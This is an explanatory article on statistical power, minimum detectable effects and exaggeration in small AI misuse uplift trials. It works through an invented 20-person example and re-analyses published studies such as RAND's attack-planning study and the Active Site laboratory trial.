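# Statistical power and minimum detectable effects in small AI uplift studies

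## Uplift studies and the meaning of statistical power

An uplift study is an experiment that measures uplift, the improvement in people's performance at a task when they have access to an AI system rather than only existing tools such as the internet. Some studies test harmless skills like programming, but much of the attention goes to misuse, such as whether a chatbot would help a novice do something dangerous in biology or break into a computer network. Benchmarks, which test a model on fixed questions without a human user, can't settle this because a model may be able to give the right answer while its user fails to elicit it or act on it. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people experienced in running uplift studies, and describes the results of such studies as a growing influence on decisions about releasing and regulating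 AI models.

Most of these studies are small, which limits their statistical power, the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if that effect exists. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About Statistical Power*, a guide from a network of researchers who run field experiments in politics, describes power as the ability to tell signal from noise. A study with few participants and a lot of noise can miss even a very large effect.

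### An invented study of 20 people

In an invented study, twenty novices each get a day to attempt a technical task. A random draw puts ten in the AI arm, with a chatbot and the internet, and ten in the control arm, with the internet alone. A grader scores each attempt from 0 to 10 without knowing which tools the novice had. The control arm's scores are 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 6 and 7, an average of 4.0. The AI arm's scores are 2, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 7, 7, 7 and 9, an average of 5.5, which is 1.5 points higher.

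Random assignment rules out one explanation for the difference other than the chatbot. If the participants had picked their own arms, the keenest might all have chosen the chatbot, and their keenness would look like uplift. But random assignment doesn't make the two arms identical. Suppose the chatbot is useless, and each of the 20 participants would have got the same score in either arm. There are 184,756 ways to divide them into two arms of ten, and in somewhat more than a quarter of these the arms differ by over a point in either direction, purely because of who landed where. J-PAL's *Essentials of Sample Size and Power* (2023), teaching slides from a network of economists who run trials of anti-poverty programs, illustrates this with data from an Indian schooling experiment, in which different samples of 200 from the same data give different estimates of the program's effect.

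How big these accidental gaps get depends on how much individuals differ. The standard deviation (SD) measures that. It is, roughly, the typical distance between one person's score and the average of their arm, and in the invented study it is about 2 points. The standard error is the same idea applied to the gap between the arms: how far the gap typically wanders from one repetition of the study to the next. Averaging over n people divides the variance (the SD squared) by n, and the variances of the two arms' averages add up. For two arms of n people each, then:

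standard error = SD × √(2/n)

With ten people per arm, √(2/10) is 0.447, and the standard error is about 0.9 points. The observed gap of 1.5 points is only 1.7 times the standard error.

Dividing the gap by the SD instead gives 0.75 SD units. Effects in these units can be compared between a 10-point scale and a 100-point scale. J-PAL's *Power calculations*, a longer guide from the same network, repeats the old rule of thumb that 0.2 SD is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The rule comes from psychology experiments on undergraduates, and J-PAL notes that it may not apply in other settings.

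### Two ways to be wrong

The usual test starts from the assumption that the chatbot has no effect. The P value is the probability, on that assumption, of a gap at least as large as the one observed. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) emphasize in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that it also depends on every other assumption in the calculation. Before seeing the data, researchers choose a cut-off called alpha, usually 5 percent, and they call the result statistically significant if P is at or below it. Alpha is the false positive rate. If researchers tested many chatbots that had no effect, with alpha set at 5 percent, 5 percent of the studies would still produce a significant gap. For the invented study, a standard t test gives P = 0.11, which is not significant at that cut-off.

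That test was two-sided. It counts large gaps in either direction, so half of alpha is for flukes in favor of the chatbot and half is for flukes against it. A one-sided test counts only gaps in favor of the chatbot and uses all of alpha for them. The threshold for significance drops from 2.10 standard errors to 1.73, and the P value halves to 0.056, which is still just above alpha. Greenland and colleagues see nothing wrong with one-sided tests when the question is one-sided, but they want authors to say when and why they use one. The question "does this help an attacker?" is arguably one-sided. The choice also changes the power, so a power figure means little without the number of sides.

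A false negative is the opposite mistake, in which the uplift is real but the test doesn't detect it. If the chatbot truly adds 2 points (one SD) and the 20-person study is repeated many times, a two-sided t test at an alpha of 5 percent will be significant in about 56 percent of the repetitions. The power is therefore about 56 percent, and the false negative rate, beta, is about 44 percent. A one-sided test at the same alpha raises the power to about 69 percent. If the chatbot adds only 1 point, which might matter a good deal on a 10-point scale, the two-sided test detects the uplift only about 18 percent of the time.

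A confidence interval gives more information than a verdict of significant or not. For the invented study, the 95 percent interval runs from −0.4 to 3.4 points. The 95 percent describes the method used to calculate the interval. If the study were repeated many times and the method's assumptions held, 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true effect. Saying that there is a 95 percent probability that the true effect lies between −0.4 and 3.4 points requires a further assumption about which effects were plausible before the study.

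Many uplift studies record success or failure instead of a score. Suppose 7 points counts as success. One of the ten people in the control arm succeeds, a base rate of 10 percent, and four of the ten with the chatbot do. The risk ratio is the second rate divided by the first, which is 4. That estimate rests on only five successes, and its 95 percent interval, by the usual approximation on a logarithmic scale, runs from about 0.5 to 30. (Fisher's exact test, two-sided, gives P = 0.30.) Real trials can also have wide intervals. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a risk ratio of 0.79 for its main result, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

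Ratios also depend heavily on which outcome is compared. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose dividing performance with AI by performance without it as the main measure of uplift, whatever the scale. For the same 20 people in the invented study, this ratio is about 1.4 for average scores (5.5 / 4.0) and 4 for successes.

### The minimum detectable effect

Power rises with the size of the true effect, so someone planning a study can calculate the smallest true effect the study would have a given chance of detecting, conventionally 80 percent. This is called the minimum detectable effect.

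The formula takes only a few steps. Measure everything in SD units, so that the standard error is simply √(2/n). The result is significant if the observed gap clears a bar of so many standard errors, and for a two-sided test at 5 percent that number is 1.96 (the "z for alpha", from the normal curve). Now suppose the true effect sits exactly at the bar. Chance pushes the observed gap above it half the time and below it half the time, so the power is only 50 percent. For 80 percent power the true effect has to sit far enough above the bar that just 20 percent of repetitions fall short, and on a normal curve that takes another 0.84 standard errors (the "z for power"). Adding the two distances gives:

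minimum detectable effect = (z for alpha + z for power) × √(2/n)

With the conventional choices, the bracket equals 2.80. The World Bank's *Back-of-the-envelope power calcs* uses the same multiplier in a version of the formula that allows for arms of different sizes. With ten people per arm, the minimum detectable effect is 2.80 × 0.447, or about 1.25 SD.

The true minimum detectable effect is slightly larger, because a study this small has to estimate the SD from its own 20 scores, which adds uncertainty that calculations based on the normal curve leave out. J-PAL's formula accounts for this by using the t distribution. For 20 people, that changes 1.96 and 0.84 to 2.10 and 0.86, which raises the minimum detectable effect to 1.32 SD.

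Even an effect of 1.25 SD is very large. In the invented study, it would raise the average score by 2.5 points, from 4.0 to 6.5. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with the chatbot would beat about nine in ten of those without it. By J-PAL's rule of thumb, an effect of 0.8 SD already counts as large. The study would detect an effect of 1.25 SD only four times out of five.

The minimum detectable effect is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of participants, so halving it takes four times as many people. For a two-sided test at 5 percent with 80 percent power, using the normal curve, the invented 20-person study can detect an effect of 1.25 SD. Detecting 0.63 SD takes 80 people, and 0.31 SD takes 320. EGAP's worked example follows the same pattern, with 500 people giving 80 percent power to detect a 5-point difference when the SD is 20. That effect is 0.25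 SD, a fifth of 1.25, and detecting it takes 25 times as many people as the invented study has.

### Why "not significant" does not mean "no uplift"

In the invented result, the gap was 1.5 points, with P = 0.11. A lab would be wrong to announce on this evidence that "our chatbot provides no uplift." The confidence interval includes zero, but it also includes 3 points, which would nearly double the average score. The best single guess is still 1.5, and the data fit a true uplift of 3 points exactly as well as they fit no uplift.

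Greenland and colleagues warn that in a small study even large effects may be "drowned in noise". In their example, two trials of the same treatment both show a difference of exactly 3, but the standard error is 2 in one trial (P = 0.13) and 1 in the other (P = 0.003). The estimated effect is the same in both trials and only the precision differs, yet a reader who sorts results into "worked" and "didn't work" would say that the trials conflict.

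*Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) cites an estimate that around half of scientific papers wrongly present a non-significant result as showing no effect. The way a result is presented seems to affect how often readers make this mistake. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 studies of how researchers, students and professionals read statistics. In research on Australian university students, 39 percent took a non-significant result to mean "no effect" when they saw it as a significance test, compared with 13 percent when they saw a confidence interval.

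Low power also inflates positive results. With ten people per arm and a two-sided test at 5 percent, the observed gap must be at least about 1.9 points to be significant. If the true uplift is 1 point, every significant result in favor of the chatbot will be at least about 1.9 times the true effect. A reader who hears only about the significant studies will therefore overestimate the uplift. It is also a mistake to take the other studies as proof of safety, because studies this small can miss a real effect.

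Nobody disputes the arithmetic. The disagreement is over what to do about it when the subject is a possible catastrophe and the participants number in the dozens. Five views have taken shape:

1. Some methodologists worry most about false alarms and want stricter tests, especially where a study has many outcomes; *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets alpha at 0.005 for novel causal claims.
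2. Vaccaro and colleagues think that missing a real danger costs more than a false alarm and ask for at least 95 percent power, a concern about costly misses that goes back at least to OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024).
3. On another view, which Vaccaro and colleagues also hold, anyone who claims that a model is safe should have to show that its uplift falls inside limits fixed in advance.
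4. A Bayesian analyst would drop the verdict and report how probable different amounts of uplift are, as Hong and colleagues did in a follow-up analysis of their trial.
5. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, would give up on power altogether in studies like these and watch closely what each person does with the AI.

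## Why uplift studies have few participants

All five views are responses to the same shortage of participants. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of chatbots on harmful tasks. They give no sample size for four of them, and the largest of the other five had 100 participants.

The list by Vaccaro and colleagues needs some corrections and additions. It lacks the group size for a 2025 study in which Anthropic asked people to plan the acquisition of a bioweapon. Each group had 8 to 10 members, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. Vaccaro and colleagues count 15 teams in the study behind *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a report from the research organization RAND, but the main comparison used 12. The list also omits the laboratory trials by Romero-Severson and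 colleagues and by Hong and colleagues, as well as *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), in which novices worked on biology problems at a computer. Anthropic has since tested 33 PhD-level biologists for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model.

| Study | Year | Number per arm | Unit of analysis | Task type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues (RAND) | 2024 | 4 without AI, 8 with | Team of three | Attack planning on paper |
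| OpenAI, experts | 2024 | 25 | Person | Written research tasks |
| OpenAI, students | 2024 | 25 | Person | Written research tasks |
| Meta | 2024 | 62, each with and without AI | Person | Cybersecurity challenge |
| Anthropic, risk questions | 2025 | 10 | Person | Written questions |
| Anthropic, virus acquisition | 2025 | 8 | Person | Scored acquisition task |
| Anthropic, weapon acquisition | 2025 | 8 to 10 | Person | Planning on paper |
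| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 2025 | 10 in total | Person | Laboratory work |
| Hong and colleagues | 2026 | 76 without AI, 77 with | Person | Laboratory work |
| Zhang and colleagues, long tasks | 2026 | About 15 per task, both arms together | Person | Coding and design |
| Zhang and colleagues, short tasks | 2026 | 10, each with and without AI | Answer | Exam-style questions |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview | 2026 | 33 in total | Person | Protocols on paper |

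A typical study in the table has around 30 participants, counting each RAND team as one. The 16 uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees were larger, with a median of 110 participants and a range from under 20 to nearly 5,000. Only seven of the 16 dealt with misuse, and the others included studies of software engineering and medicine, so the median is a poor guide to the size of misuse studies. Researchers can also study benign uses in ways that they can't study misuse. For example, a company can test whether a coding assistant helps programmers by releasing it to some customers before others and comparing them, but nobody can test help with weapons planning this way.

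### Twelve teams, not 36 people

The head count in RAND's study overstates its sample size. In 2023, researchers played malicious groups in four fictional scenarios, and each team of three wrote a plan for a biological attack. Each scenario had one team with only the internet and two teams with the internet plus a chatbot, a different one for each, for a total of 12 teams and 36 people. Eight experts scored the plans from 1 to 9 for biological or operational feasibility, and RAND combined the two kinds of score into one for each plan, so the 36 people produced 12 combined scores.

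The higher count comes from three extra teams that RAND added to one scenario. Two of them had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or chatbots, and the third knew a lot about getting around chatbots' safeguards. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, includes them and describes 15 groups of three, or 45 people. All three extra teams had a chatbot, so they had no counterparts in the control arm, and the main analysis leaves them out. (The uplift ratio of 0.94 that Vaccaro and colleagues print beside "15 teams" is in fact the ratio for the 12: 3.30 points with a chatbot against 3.52 without.)

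Even 36 overstates the sample. The members of a team shared their ideas, their chatbot and their mistakes, and they got one score between them. The unit of analysis, meaning the thing that counts as one data point, is therefore the team. There is a standard formula for people who work in groups:

effective sample size = number of people / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of people in a team, and ρ is the correlation between teammates' scores, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. When teammates share one score, ρ is 1, so 36 people count as 12. If RAND had scored each member separately and the correlation had been 0.5, they would have counted as 18. Eight expert graders can measure a plan more precisely than one can, but the study still has only 12 plans.

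Entering each plan's score three times, once for every member of the team, would shrink the standard error by a factor of about 1.7 without adding any information. A two-sided test with a nominal alpha of 5 percent would then give a false positive more than a quarter of the time. Mouton and colleagues avoided this error by comparing teams, and found that those with a chatbot scored 0.22 points lower on average (P = 0.64).

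They also wrote that their sample could have detected a difference of about 1.0 point, and that detecting 0.22 would take a sample ten times as large. Both statements look a little generous. The published scores imply a standard error of about 0.46 points, so 1.0 is roughly the gap at which a two-sided t test at 5 percent becomes significant. A true effect of that size would escape detection about half the time. For 80 percent power the effect would have to be about 1.4 points. And for a gap of 0.22 to reach significance at all, RAND would have needed about 16 times as many teams, or nearly 200. (These are illustrative calculations, which assume that the spread of scores stays the same.)

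The noise came largely from who was on each team. The two extra teams that knew little biology scored 2.12 and 1.25, while the team that knew how to get around safeguards scored 5.24, the highest of all 15. That score deserves some caution, because only four experts graded the plan and it did not go through the group discussion that lowered other teams' scores by more than half a point on average. The team also seems to have succeeded mainly by reading scientific papers. Mouton and colleagues concluded that a team's make-up probably mattered much more than whether it had a chatbot.

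Zhang and colleagues had the reverse arrangement in one part of their study, with few people and many scores. Ten novices worked through about 200 exam-style questions. Most questions went to two people each, so the plan called for nearly 400 answers. That provides plenty of data about the questions but much less about novices in general, since one unusually capable person could affect dozens of answers.

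### What keeps the numbers down

Each extra participant in a misuse study takes time and money, and may also be one more person who has learned something about biological threats. OpenAI gave all three as reasons for stopping at 100 people. It intended to repeat the evaluation with a new group each time, and it expected other developers to run their own, so the number of people exposed would keep growing. It wanted to keep that number as low as it could without ruining the study. It also based each of the five tasks on a different process and a different biological agent, so that no participant would learn how to make any one weapon from start to finish.

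This reason matters less when the tasks are safe stand-ins for the dangerous ones. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend using such stand-ins, but warn that performance on them doesn't always predict performance on the real task. Researchers can therefore recruit more participants if they accept a less direct test.

Vetting shrinks the pool further. OpenAI accepted only US citizens and permanent residents, who had to pass a criminal background check, sign a confidentiality agreement and complete training. The experts worked at a secure site under observation, without their phones, because some of them were using a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions. Every session needed proctors, and OpenAI capped sessions at five hours for security reasons. Space also limits enrollment. Hong and colleagues needed a fully equipped biology laboratory with separate areas for the two arms, and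 they split participants into morning and afternoon sessions so there would be enough workstations.

Researchers can't recruit would-be attackers, the people whose performance matters most, so they use proxies such as students or professionals. Skilled proxies are scarce and their time is expensive, in biology and in other fields. Paskov and colleagues interviewed one researcher who had studied the use of AI in legal work with law students because practicing lawyers cost too much. Some researchers also choose a smaller, more carefully selected group, hoping for less noise or fewer dropouts.

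The scarcity of experts has become more important as the risk in question has shifted from novices to specialists. In 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare expertise that a well-resourced team would need for a novel chemical or biological weapon. Outside reviewers agreed, but they objected that this judgment relied heavily on evaluations that may have involved fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. Much of this work was red-teaming, in which people probe a model for dangerous abilities, so the usual power calculation doesn't apply directly, but feedback from three people still depends heavily on which three the company found.

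Long tasks use up the available participants and money. OpenAI gave 100 participants up to five hours each, or at most 500 hours in total. RAND allowed 80 hours per person over seven weeks, or up to 2,880 hours for 12 data points, which would have been enough for 576 of OpenAI's sessions. Hong and colleagues scheduled 39 four-hour sessions for each of 153 people, or almost 24,000 hours. Long studies also lose participants. Of the 153 people, 25 left early or missed too many sessions to meet the attendance rule.

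Shorter tasks would allow more participants but might not measure what the study is about. OpenAI acknowledged that a real attacker wouldn't face a five-hour limit. Zhang and colleagues allowed up to 13 hours for their longest task because they thought that testing a single question and answer could give a wrong estimate of what someone might achieve by working with several models for hours. A researcher with a fixed budget therefore has to judge whether a precise estimate for a short task is more useful than an imprecise estimate for a realistic one.

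Commercial deadlines are another reason studies are small. In a post for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, Luca Righetti estimates that companies typically have a few days to a few weeks between finishing training and planning a release, which is less time than a rigorous trial takes. Righetti was a senior author on the trial by Hong and colleagues, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. Recruiting for longer would add participants, but the model being tested could change in the meantime. Zhang and colleagues gave their participants Claude Opus 4 when it came out halfway through data collection, and only 11 percent of participants used it.

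### Money and staff

The trial by Hong and colleagues cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. It also took four people at Active Site, which ran the trial, over a year of dedicated work. They had to design and pilot the laboratory tasks, get ethics approval, find 153 novices who could come in five days a week, and run the study for eight weeks. Righetti argues that the main barrier to more trials is finding people who can do this work, especially the operations, and that cost matters less than people assume. For comparison, he estimates that two well-known biology benchmarks cost $0.4 million and $2.9 million.

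Developers can rerun a benchmark on every new model, whereas a trial needs new participants. Righetti argues that the yearly costs are still closer than they look, because models now tend to beat the experts on a new benchmark within months, after which it can no longer rule out much risk. He has an interest in the matter, since he helped to run the trial and his post advertises jobs at Active Site. OpenAI called studies with human participants expensive and said that it couldn't avoid most of the costs, because they came from security or from the number of participants and the hours each one needed.

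Companies can contract out some of the work instead of building a team. For its weapon-acquisition trial, Anthropic found participants through the contractors Sepal AI and Mercor and had the consulting firm Deloitte grade the plans. Each group still had at most ten participants. The Future of Life Institute listed no comparable trials at six other developers. These included OpenAI and Meta, whose trials in the table date from 2024.

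Righetti's argument explains why there are so few trials better than it explains why each one is small. An experienced team could set up the next trial faster, but it would still need space for the participants and enough of their time. Righetti says most of the costs are fixed, so a trial four times as large might cost much less than four times as much. But on the same schedule, the larger trial would need about 95,000 hours of participants' time in the laboratory and would only halve the minimum detectable effect.

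## The effects that studies of this size can detect

Most of the misuse studies described so far had between 8 and 77 people in each arm. The table below shows how much uplift studies of this size can detect. For test scores, it gives the minimum detectable effect. For pass-or-fail tasks, it gives the success rate that people with AI would need to reach for a study to detect uplift from a base rate of 5, 20 or 50 percent.

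| People per arm | Difference in average score | Rate needed with AI, from 5% | From 20% | From 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 8 | 1.51 SD | 75% | 90% | Out of reach (power at most 36%) |
| 6 without AI, 12 with | 1.49 SD | 72% | 88% | Out of reach (power at most 66%) |
| 10 and 10 | 1.32 SD | 70% | 88% | Out of reach (power at most 62%) |
| 25 and 25 | 0.81 SD | 39% | 61% | 89% |
| 50 and 50 | 0.57 SD | 26% | 48% | 78% |
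| 77 and 77 | 0.45 SD | 21% | 42% | 73% |

These are illustrative calculations for two-sided tests, with alpha at 5 percent and power at 80 percent. The scores column uses the t distribution. The other columns use Fisher's exact test, which stays valid even when only a few people succeed. For arms of 50 and 77 at the two higher base rates, the counts are large enough for a normal approximation to Fisher's test. The row with unequal arms matches a recent trial with arms of 6 and 12. Those 18 people give the same standard error for the difference in average scores as 16 people in two equal arms.

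With ten or fewer people per arm, a study is likely to detect only very large effects. If 5 percent of people can do a task with the internet alone, the chatbot has to raise that to about 70 percent. If half can already do it, no effect is large enough to detect reliably. Even if everyone with the chatbot succeeded, only 62 percent of studies with ten people per arm would find a significant difference, because the control arm would often do well enough by chance to hide it.

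The smallest detectable effect also depends on the base rate. With 77 people per arm, it is a rise of 16 percentage points from a base rate of 5 percent and 23 points from a base rate of 50 percent. The first rise is smaller in percentage points but larger as a risk ratio, about 4 compared with 1.5. A trial of this size on a very hard task can therefore miss a tripling of the success rate, such as a rise from 5 to 15 percent.

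Some real effects may be large enough for a small study to detect. Zhang and colleagues found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as those without it (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). If a similar ratio applied to a pass-or-fail task with a base rate of 20 percent, 25 people per arm would be more than enough. At a base rate of 5 percent, the study would need about 77 per arm. Vaccaro and colleagues give fivefold uplift as an example of the smallest effect a safety study should be planned to detect, and they want 95 percent power to detect it. From a base rate of 5 percent, that requires roughly 90 people per arm (two-sided, alpha 5 percent, normal approximation), more than any of the misuse trials described so far had.

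Sample size matters even more when significance is part of the definition of uplift. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested an Amazon model's help with planning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. It calls uplift "material" only if it is statistically significant and of meaningful magnitude, and it confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. Under that rule, an observed difference of 0.9 SD would not count as material in a study with ten people per arm. With 50 per arm, a difference of 0.4 SD would be statistically significant, but it would still have to be large enough to be meaningful.

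Reporting the minimum detectable effect beside each null result makes the result easier to interpret and requires no additional data. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), an experiment on whether conversations with chatbots shift people's values, reports these effects at 80 percent power, even though it had 50 participants in each of four conditions and more than 99 percent power to detect a difference of one SD between any two of them. Readers of an uplift study with ten people per arm would learn a lot from the same practice, because "no significant uplift" is much less reassuring when the minimum detectable effect is 1.3 SD.

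### The Active Site trial

The sample size in the bottom row of the table is close to that of the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which the nonprofit Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The trial is the best example of how a careful study can end up with little power, because Hong and colleagues published their plan, their result and why the two differed.

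The 153 novices were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Everyone got four hours of training in using chatbots before an independent statistician randomly assigned them to an arm. For the 39 sessions that followed, people in the AI arm could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. In the internet arm, filters blocked chatbots, and participants could read online forums but not post questions. Participants in both arms had to find their own methods without instruction and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results didn't know which arm a sample came from.

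There were five tasks, and three of them formed the core: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The primary outcome was success at all three. In the AI arm, 4 of 77 people managed it (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet arm (6.6 percent). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62, and a one-sided Fisher's exact test gave P = 0.76. People who dropped out counted as failures, but leaving them out hardly changes the ratio. (A pooled analysis and a count of intermediate steps both leaned toward a modest benefit from AI.)

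The comparison is based on nine successes, four in the AI arm and five in the internet arm. Active Site points out that one or two lucky participants could change the result. Two more successes in the AI arm would have moved the risk ratio from 0.79 to 1.18. With five successes in the internet arm, the AI arm would have needed 13, or 17 percent of its participants, for a significant result.

The trial still provides evidence against very large effects. The 95 percent interval for the difference in success rates, rather than their ratio, runs from −9.9 to 6.9 percentage points. An uplift of 20 points, about what the researchers had planned for, is therefore hard to reconcile with the data. A doubling of the success rate from 6.6 to 13 percent is still compatible with them, and that might matter more to someone worried about rare events.

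### What went wrong with the power calculation

The trial's plan relied on pilot simulations, which put the success rate for the three core tasks together at 18.8 percent with the internet and 40.4 percent with AI. Detecting that difference with 90 percent power, using a one-sided z-test with alpha at 5 percent, takes about 75 people per arm. The trial had that many, but its actual success rates didn't match the simulated ones.

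In the internet arm, 55 percent of participants succeeded at growing cells, close to the 53 percent assumed in the simulations. But only about 18 percent assembled DNA and 12 percent produced the virus, compared with assumed rates of 58.5 and 42 percent. The AI arm fell even further short on DNA assembly, with 16 percent succeeding compared with an assumed 85.5. Since the primary outcome required success at all three tasks, the low success rates on two of them were enough to push it close to zero. The researchers had even cut the pass mark for virus production to a fifth of its original level before they learned who was in which arm.

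Some of the failures may have been due more to the chatbots of 2025 than to novices' lab skills. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI arm were counted as having requested the right materials for the DNA task. By their last attempt, only 29 were using the right pieces with the right method, and 12 of those 29 succeeded. The mid-2025 models gave advice with several serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. A new trial could therefore find more uplift, and the larger effect would give it more power.

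Outside forecasters had also expected more. While the trial was under way, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the result: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report median forecasts of 12 percent for the internet arm and 27 percent for the AI arm. The superforecasters came closest, with 8 and 16 percent, and the virologists were furthest off, with 30 and 40 percent. (These are small groups too, and the differences between them are noisy.)

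Hong and colleagues mention both the overall forecast and their own assumptions just before giving the figure of 75 people per arm, but that figure fits only their own assumptions. The next table shows the power the trial would have had if each set of predictions had been correct. It uses the actual arms of 76 and 77 people and the test the researchers ended up using, a one-sided Fisher's exact test at the 5 percent level. They switched from the z-test because so few people had succeeded, and did so before seeing the results by arm.

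| Source of the rates | Internet | AI | Power (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot simulations | 18.8% | 40.4% | 88% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 70% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 36% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | About 30% |

At the success rates the forecasters predicted, the trial's power would have been well under the planned 90 percent. The original z-test would have had slightly more power, about 76 percent, but reaching 90 percent would have taken roughly 118 people per arm. The superforecasters, who were the most accurate, expected AI to double the success rate, and the trial would probably have missed that doubling. Bad luck with the tasks therefore does not fully explain the low power, because the plan depended on AI having a very large effect.

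After learning the results, the forecasters predicted that 7 percent of the AI arm would succeed in a 2026 repeat of the trial and 11 percent in a 2030 one. With a base rate of 6.6 percent, a repeat of the same size would have less than one chance in four of detecting even the 2030 figure (one-sided Fisher's exact test, alpha 5 percent). It would be much more likely to detect the sort of result that would alarm people. In his post for METR, Righetti uses an uplift of 15 percentage points as an example of a larger future result, and a repeat would detect that slightly more than 80 percent of the time. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to imagine 25 percent success with AI and 5 percent without, a gap that a repeat would have more than 95 percent power to detect. On that assumption, the median forecast for the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3 to 0.7 percent.

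### Power after the results are in

Hong and colleagues also calculated power afterward, taking the success rate in the internet arm as given. They report about 36 percent power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73 percent for an odds ratio of 3. (Odds are successes divided by failures. From a base rate of 6.6 percent, these odds ratios mean success rates of about 12 and 17 percent with AI.) These figures may be too high. Power is about 24 and 59 percent with the one-sided Fisher's exact test that the researchers used, and about 35 and 69 percent with the z-test from the original plan, which is much closer to the published numbers. For 80 percent power with Fisher's test, the true success rate with AI would have had to be about 21 percent, more than three times the base rate.

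Calculations like these are useful because the effect size is chosen independently of the trial's results. An analyst picks an effect large enough to matter, such as a doubling or tripling of the odds, and calculates how often a trial like this one would detect it. Only the base rate, which the planners had guessed wrong, is taken from the results.

Observed power is a different quantity, the power a study would have if the true effect equaled the one it happened to observe. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, showed that it adds no information beyond the P value. In any given test, the observed effect and its standard error determine both. A result exactly on the threshold for significance always has an observed power of about 50 percent, and a result that misses the threshold generally has less. The invented study of 20 people, with its gap of 1.5 points and P = 0.11, has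 an observed power a bit under 40 percent. The Active Site trial has an observed power of about 1 percent in a one-sided test, but that low figure means only that the AI arm did slightly worse.

Observed power can also mislead people who compare null results. When two studies both fail to find a significant effect, the one that came closer to significance has the higher observed power. Someone who trusts high-powered nulls would therefore treat it as the better evidence of no effect, even though its data are less compatible with no effect. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a study of how people behave in a simulated AI race, cites Hoenig and Heisey to explain why it doesn't report post-hoc power for its null result (P = 0.84).

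Hoenig and Heisey go further, and part of their criticism also applies to minimum detectable effects. A nonsignificant result doesn't show that the true effect is smaller than the detectable effect, even when power was high. In their example, the observed effect is 2 and the 95 percent interval runs from about 0 to 4, so the result just misses significance. Power to detect an effect of 4 was 97 percent, but the data don't rule out 4, because it lies inside the interval. Hoenig and Heisey therefore think that once the data are in, researchers should rely only on the confidence interval.

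*The Use of "Post-Hoc Power" Calculations* (2026) objects to treating power calculations as sound if researchers do them before a study and suspect if they do them afterward. It also cites a warning not to extend the case against observed power to every calculation made after data collection. That seems right for uplift studies. The interval of 0.24 to 2.62 is the better guide to what the Active Site trial found, but a regulator might reasonably use the power figures to judge whether a trial of this kind was ever likely to detect a worrying effect.

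### How small studies exaggerate

Low power also distorts the results that do reach significance. In the invented 20-person study, a true uplift of 1 point, or 0.5 SD, would reach significance in the chatbot's favor only if the study overstated it by a factor of at least 1.9. (The normal curve, which the next few figures use, gives a minimum of 1.75 and about 20 percent power for a two-sided test at 5 percent.)

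The minimum understates the problem, since most significant estimates are above the threshold. On average they are about 2.25 times the true effect. Gelman and Carlin (2014) call this average the exaggeration ratio in *Beyond Power Calculations*. At 80 percent power the ratio is only 1.12, which hardly matters, but it becomes a problem when power falls below about 50 percent. If the true uplift were 0.2 SD, a study with ten people per arm would have 7 percent power, and its significant results would exaggerate the uplift more than fivefold on average. About one in nine of those results would have the wrong sign, suggesting that the chatbot made people perform worse.

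Even a large study can give misleading results if the effect is small relative to the noise. Gelman and Carlin's main example is a survey of 2,972 people in which the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely to have a daughter as their first child (P = 0.015). Earlier research on the sex ratio suggests that any real difference would be well under 1 point. Even if it were a full point, significant results from a survey of this size would overstate it about eightfold on average, and roughly one in five would point in the wrong direction.

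The same thing could have happened in the Active Site trial. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the true risk ratio would have been about 1.9. But with five successes in the internet arm, the AI arm needed 13 to reach significance, a risk ratio of 2.6. A significant result would therefore have overstated the effect by at least a third.

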